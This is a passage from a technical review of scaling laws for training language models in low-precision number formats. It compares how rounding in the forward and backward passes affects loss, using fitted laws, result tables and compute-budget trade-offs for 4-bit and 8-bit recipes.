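With fitted values of α = 0.24 and β = 0.52, the penalty shrinks as the model grows and rises with the amount of data. More data therefore lowers the loss at first but eventually raises it. For a model with a billion parameters, the law predicts that this turning point comes at 0.4 trillion tokens in the 4-bit format E2M1 and at 27 trillion in the 8-bit format E4M3. The 366 runs used 10 to 100 billion tokens and models of 41 to 679 million parameters, so most of them ended well short of their turning points. However, the fitted constants give a turning point near 21 billion tokens for a 41-million-parameter model in a 3-bit format. The law reportedly also made accurate predictions for models of 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters.

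The law describes a limited kind of low-precision training. The runs used rounding to nearest and rounded only three of the six factors in a layer's multiplications, namely the weights in both passes and the activations in the weight gradient. Every multiplication therefore kept one factor in 16 bits, but hardware speeds up only when both factors have fewer bits. Rounding the forward activations or the incoming gradients did much more harm.

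With groups of 16 numbers, the law puts the turning point of a four-billion-parameter model near 0.9 trillion tokens. Dory1.0-4B, whose name suggests about that size, was trained mostly in 4 bits for about 4.5 trillion tokens, and its developers are unlikely to have continued that long if the loss was rising. The predicted turning point may therefore depend on how these runs rounded numbers, as well as on the number of bits.

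The penalty for low precision grows with the amount of data, so the best precision rises with the compute budget. Increasing the budget a thousandfold raises the best number of bits by only about 19%, and it stays between 4 and 8 for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations.

Theory gives some support to both laws. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in linear regression, the additive error of integer formats reduces the effective model size, but the multiplicative error of floating-point formats does not. Both kinds of error also add a separate penalty. E2M1 mixes the two kinds, so the theory does not establish which law suits 4-bit training.

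### Forward rounding as lost parameters, backward rounding as lost data

Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, gave each pass its own effect:

L = (A·(f_M·M)^(-α) + C·(f_N·N)^(-β))^γ + E

Rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters to a fraction f_M of the actual number, because it limits what the model can represent. Rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of training data to a fraction f_N, because noisier gradients need more examples to average out. The exponent γ here is unrelated to the constant of Kumar and colleagues. The experiments used models of 30 to 200 million parameters trained on 25 to 800 tokens per parameter. The 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores numbers in E2M1 with one power-of-two scale for every 32 numbers.

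Castro and colleagues tested several rounding methods in each pass. The next table gives the two fitted shares and the squared error on normally distributed numbers. The data share comes from runs with 800 tokens per parameter.

| Rounding method | Mean squared error | Share of parameters kept, forward | Share of data kept, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.0284 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Nearest | 0.0140 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
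| *QuEST* | 0.0135 | 0.65 | 0.18 |

In the forward pass, the method with the smallest squared error keeps the most parameters, so stochastic rounding does worst. This pattern does not hold in the backward pass, where *QuEST* has nearly the same squared error as nearest rounding but wastes more than four fifths of the data. *QuEST* clips large values, which tends to shrink the gradient, but average shrinkage alone cannot explain the difference, since it is 1.3% for *QuEST* and 0.9% for nearest rounding.

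Nearest rounding of the backward pass gave lower losses in short runs, but stochastic rounding did better beyond about 400 tokens per parameter. This would be expected if random errors average out over a long run and systematic ones do not. Castro and colleagues therefore combined *QuEST* in the forward pass with stochastic rounding in the backward pass. In runs of up to 400 tokens per parameter, this combination gave an effective parameter count of 0.64 times the actual count and an effective amount of data of 0.94 times the actual amount.

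### Which part of a 4-bit recipe raises the loss

Developers usually report results for a 4-bit recipe as a whole, which hides the contribution of each part. Kim and colleagues separated two recipes into their parts and trained a 430-million-parameter model once with each combination of parts, on the same 12.8 billion tokens in the same order. The two recipes were NVFP4, which NVIDIA published in 2025, and the one in *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026).

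Both recipes round to the nearest grid point in the forward pass. NVIDIA's recipe uses one scale for each block of 16 by 16 weights, so the backward pass can reuse the rounded weights in transposed form. *Quartet II* uses one scale for each group of 16 numbers. It tries two scales per group, mapping the largest number to 6 or to 4, and keeps the better one. This helps because E2M1 has no value between 4 and 6.

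The simplest option in the backward pass is stochastic rounding alone. NVIDIA's recipe also applies a random rotation to both factors of the weight gradient before rounding. The rotation spreads large values over many entries and cancels in the product, because (XR)(RᵀY) = XY for a rotation R.

*Quartet II* replaces stochastic rounding of the individual numbers with a method called MS-EDEN. It rotates groups of 128 numbers and rounds them to nearest, which gives a vector Q(x) whose main systematic error is its length. It then multiplies each group's scale by the correction

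S = ⟨x, x⟩/⟨x, Q(x)⟩,

where x is the rotated group. In practice, S lies between about 0.94 and 1.06, while neighbouring 8-bit scales differ by at least about 6%. The method therefore rounds the corrected scale stochastically, so that the correction survives on average. Its squared error on normal data is 0.0094, against 0.0235 for plain stochastic rounding and 0.0090 for nearest rounding.

The table gives the increase in validation loss, in percent, over the 16-bit run, whose loss was 3.245.

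| Backward pass | 16-bit forward pass | 4-bit forward, *Quartet II* scales | 4-bit forward, NVIDIA scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| MS-EDEN | 0.36 | 1.07 | not tested |
| Rotation and stochastic rounding | 0.32 | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Plain stochastic rounding | 0.72 | 1.42 | 1.69 |

Forward rounding alone raised the loss by 0.94% to 1.22%, and backward rounding alone raised it by 0.32% to 0.72%. The rotation more than halved the increase from backward rounding. With the rotation in place, the much lower squared error of MS-EDEN made little further difference, and with an exact forward pass MS-EDEN did slightly worse than stochastic rounding after a rotation. Differences of a few hundredths of a percent may be noise, since each combination had only one run.

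The combined increase in loss was always smaller than the sum of the separate increases. MS-EDEN and the *Quartet II* forward pass together raised the loss by 1.07%, while their separate increases sum to 1.30%. In Wang and Mahoney's regression theory, however, forward and backward errors reinforce each other, so their combined harm exceeds the sum of their separate harms.

The greater sensitivity of the forward pass agrees with their rule for the last iterate, but the comparison is loose, because these recipes round deterministically and the law of Kim and colleagues describes the loss of the rounded model. In the *Quartet* experiments, the stochastic forward rounding that the theory describes did more harm than nearest rounding. The theory also predicts that the gap between the passes widens with model width, but Kim and colleagues trained models between 1,408 and 2,048 units wide, a range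 too narrow to test this.

### An error that scaling does not remove

Kim and colleagues keep the two shares of the *Quartet* law and add a constant for each pass:

L = (A·(f_M·M)^(-α) + C·(f_N·N)^(-β))^γ + e_f + e_b + E

The constants e_f and e_b depend on the rounding methods but not on the model size or the data. Kim and colleagues motivate them with a bound for SGD with a high-precision copy w of the weights. Let ŵ be the rounded weights, q* the best weights on the grid, and G a bound on the root-mean-square gradient at the rounded weights. Let b be the bias of the gradient estimate. With a convex loss, deterministic forward rounding and a learning rate of c/√T, the average loss of the rounded model exceeds the loss at q* by at most

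(1/(2√T))·[‖w₁ − q*‖²/c + c·mean‖g‖²] + G·√(mean‖ŵ − w‖²) + mean(‖b‖·‖w − q*‖),

where g is the gradient estimate, means run over the steps, and expectations over the randomness are left out.

The proof uses convexity to bound the excess loss at each step by the gradient at ŵ times the distance ŵ − q*, which is the sum of w − q* and the rounding error ŵ − w. Summed over the run, the part with w − q* telescopes and leaves the first term, which shrinks as training continues. The rounding error gives the second term and any bias in the gradient gives the third, and these two need not shrink. An upper bound cannot show that an error persists, so Kim and colleagues add the one-weight example described earlier, in which the rounded weight oscillates forever.

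To test the law, Kim and colleagues trained 375 Qwen3-type models with 280 to 910 million parameters on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. The runs cover every combination of three forward methods (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) and five backward methods (16-bit, 8-bit and the three 4-bit methods in the table above). The test also used 84 published runs from the *Quartet* experiments, which cover two forward and two backward methods.

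They fitted the law to part of each grid and predicted the rest. In one test, they predicted the loss of larger models than any in the fit. For the *Quartet* grid, they fitted the law to models with up to 100 million parameters and predicted runs with 200 million. For the Qwen3 grid, they fitted it to models with up to 640 million and predicted runs with 910 million. In the other test, they predicted runs with more data than any in the fit. They went from at most 400 tokens per parameter to 800 in the *Quartet* grid, and from at most 30 billion tokens to 35.8 billion in the Qwen3 grid. The table gives the mean squared prediction error in units of 0.00001, with and without each constant.

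| Held-out runs | *Quartet* law | Full law | Without e_f | Without e_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quartet* grid, larger model | 16.5 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 1.7 |
| *Quartet* grid, more data | 9.0 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 grid, larger model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 grid, more data | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Geometric mean | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

Removing the forward constant triples the geometric mean error. Most of that increase comes from the *Quartet* grid, where the error for the larger model rises thirteenfold. On the Qwen3 grid, the errors rise by 50% and 67%. The evidence for the backward constant is weaker, since removing it raises the geometric mean error by only 9% and improves the prediction in two of the four tests.

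In the fit to the Qwen3 grid, a 4-bit forward pass has the same effect as keeping 92% of the parameters and adding a constant 0.015 to the loss. For the 430-million-parameter model trained on 12.8 billion tokens, the effective loss of parameters adds another 0.013, so the predicted increase is 0.028. The measured increase was 0.030. The constant for an 8-bit forward pass is about 0.002.

The fitted backward terms are harder to reconcile with the theory. All three 4-bit backward methods have a fitted data share of 1.000, so all their harm in the fitted law comes from the constant. This constant is 0.008 with a rotation and 0.021 for plain stochastic rounding. But stochastic rounding is unbiased, so the third term of the bound vanishes, and the extra variance from rounding enters only the first term, which shrinks with training.

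The measurements fit a constant penalty better than a loss of training data. If rounding had only wasted data, its penalty would have fallen by more than 40% between the shortest and the longest runs. The constant may come from the noise floor of the last iterate, which depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Kim and colleagues used one batch size throughout and one peak learning rate for each model. They did lower the learning rate over the last tenth of each run, which should remove part of this noise. If noise is the cause, a larger batch or a longer decay could reduce the constant without adding bits, but they did not test this.

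### Can a larger budget buy the loss back?

If rounding only shrinks the effective model and data, a larger model and more data can always compensate. Castro and colleagues fitted shares of 0.64 and 0.94. If 8-bit training loses nothing, a 4-bit run therefore needs a product of parameters and tokens 1/(0.64 × 0.94) = 1.66 times as large as an 8-bit run to reach the same loss. A 4-bit recipe that runs more than 1.66 times as fast as 8-bit training is then better at every budget. Castro and colleagues measured a speedup of up to about 1.8 for transformer blocks on an NVIDIA RTX 5090.

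A constant error changes this, because it stays the same while the rest of the loss falls. In the Qwen3 fit of Kim and colleagues, the constants of the best 4-bit recipe exceed those of 8-bit training by 0.020. At the scale of their 430-million-parameter run, lowering the loss by that much would take about 13% more compute, if model size and data grow in the same proportion. At a budget 300 times as large, the same reduction would take about 65% more. A 4-bit recipe would then have to run 1.65 times as fast as 8-bit training to make up for its larger constants.

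Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of model size, data and precision at each compute budget. If 4-bit recipes run 3 times as fast as 16-bit ones and 8-bit recipes 1.8 times as fast, the best precision rises from 4 to 8 bits at around 10²⁰ operations for the forward pass and around 5 × 10²² for the backward pass, counted in 16-bit equivalents. The backward pass can stay in 4 bits at larger budgets because it accounts for two thirds of the compute and has a smaller constant. They present the rise in the best precision as a departure from earlier laws, but the Capybara law already implied a slow rise.

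The largest run in the Qwen3 grid used about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, so the switch in the forward pass falls within the measured range. The switch in the backward pass comes at about 300 times as many operations, roughly the 5 × 10²² needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in 16 bits.

Several features of the experiments limit how far they can settle the question:

- The held-out model in the Qwen3 grid is only 42% larger than the largest one in the fit, and the held-out token count only 19% larger.
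- To save compute, Kim and colleagues continued longer runs from shorter ones, so the 375 runs are not independent.
- They tuned the learning rate only for 16-bit training. Ozkara and colleagues found that stochastic rounding of the weight update matched mixed precision only after separate tuning, so some of the measured penalty could reflect a poorly chosen learning rate.

NVIDIA's recipe raised the loss by 1.41% in the 430-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in NVIDIA's own 12-billion-parameter model. If rounding acted only like a loss of parameters and data, the gap should have narrowed as the model grew. This is only suggestive evidence of an error that persists at larger scales, because the two runs also differ in architecture, data and other settings.

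*Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that 4-bit models of 1.3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had losses close to those of 16-bit training after 100 billion tokens. For the largest model that is about 8 tokens per parameter, far fewer than in the Qwen3 grid, so the result provides little evidence about long runs.

### What developers do now

Eight-bit training is the more established choice. Castro and colleagues treat it as lossless and credit it with part of the efficiency of the large language model DeepSeek-V3. The small constants that Kim and colleagues fitted for 8 bits support treating it as lossless, at least for models of up to 910 million parameters.

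Current 4-bit recipes combine nearest rounding in the forward pass with unbiased gradients. Panferov and colleagues describe how these recipes developed. In 2025, Castro and colleagues and *FP4 All the Way* independently introduced the first stable ways to round all the main multiplications to 4 bits. *FP4 All the Way* tested its recipe on up to a trillion tokens, emulating 4-bit arithmetic rather than using 4-bit hardware. NVIDIA's later recipe uses random rotations in the backward pass and keeps some layers in higher precision. Panferov and colleagues trained models of up to 1.9 billion parameters on 38 billion tokens with *Quartet II*.

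A whole training run speeds up much less than its multiplications do. The *Quartet II* routines run up to 4.2 times as fast as 16-bit ones on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, but the Dory1.0-4B run was about 20% faster than 16-bit training. The budget calculations above assume that the full speedup of the multiplications applies to the whole run, so they overstate the advantage of 4 bits on such systems.

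Developers also raise the precision where 4 bits do the most harm. The Dory1.0-4B and NVIDIA runs, for example, did this near the end of training. Kim and colleagues advise raising the precision of the forward pass first.

Another common choice is to keep the first and last blocks of the network in higher precision. According to Kim and colleagues, NVIDIA's recipe does this, and so does a recipe for reinforcement learning that the AI company humans& published in July 2026. Kim and colleagues tested mixes of 8-bit and 4-bit blocks in models of up to 910 million parameters. With half the blocks in 4 bits in the backward pass, keeping the first and last blocks in 8 bits left 33% of the loss gap between the two formats, while keeping the middle blocks in 8 bits left 71%. In the forward pass, about half the gap remained whichever blocks were kept in 8 bits.
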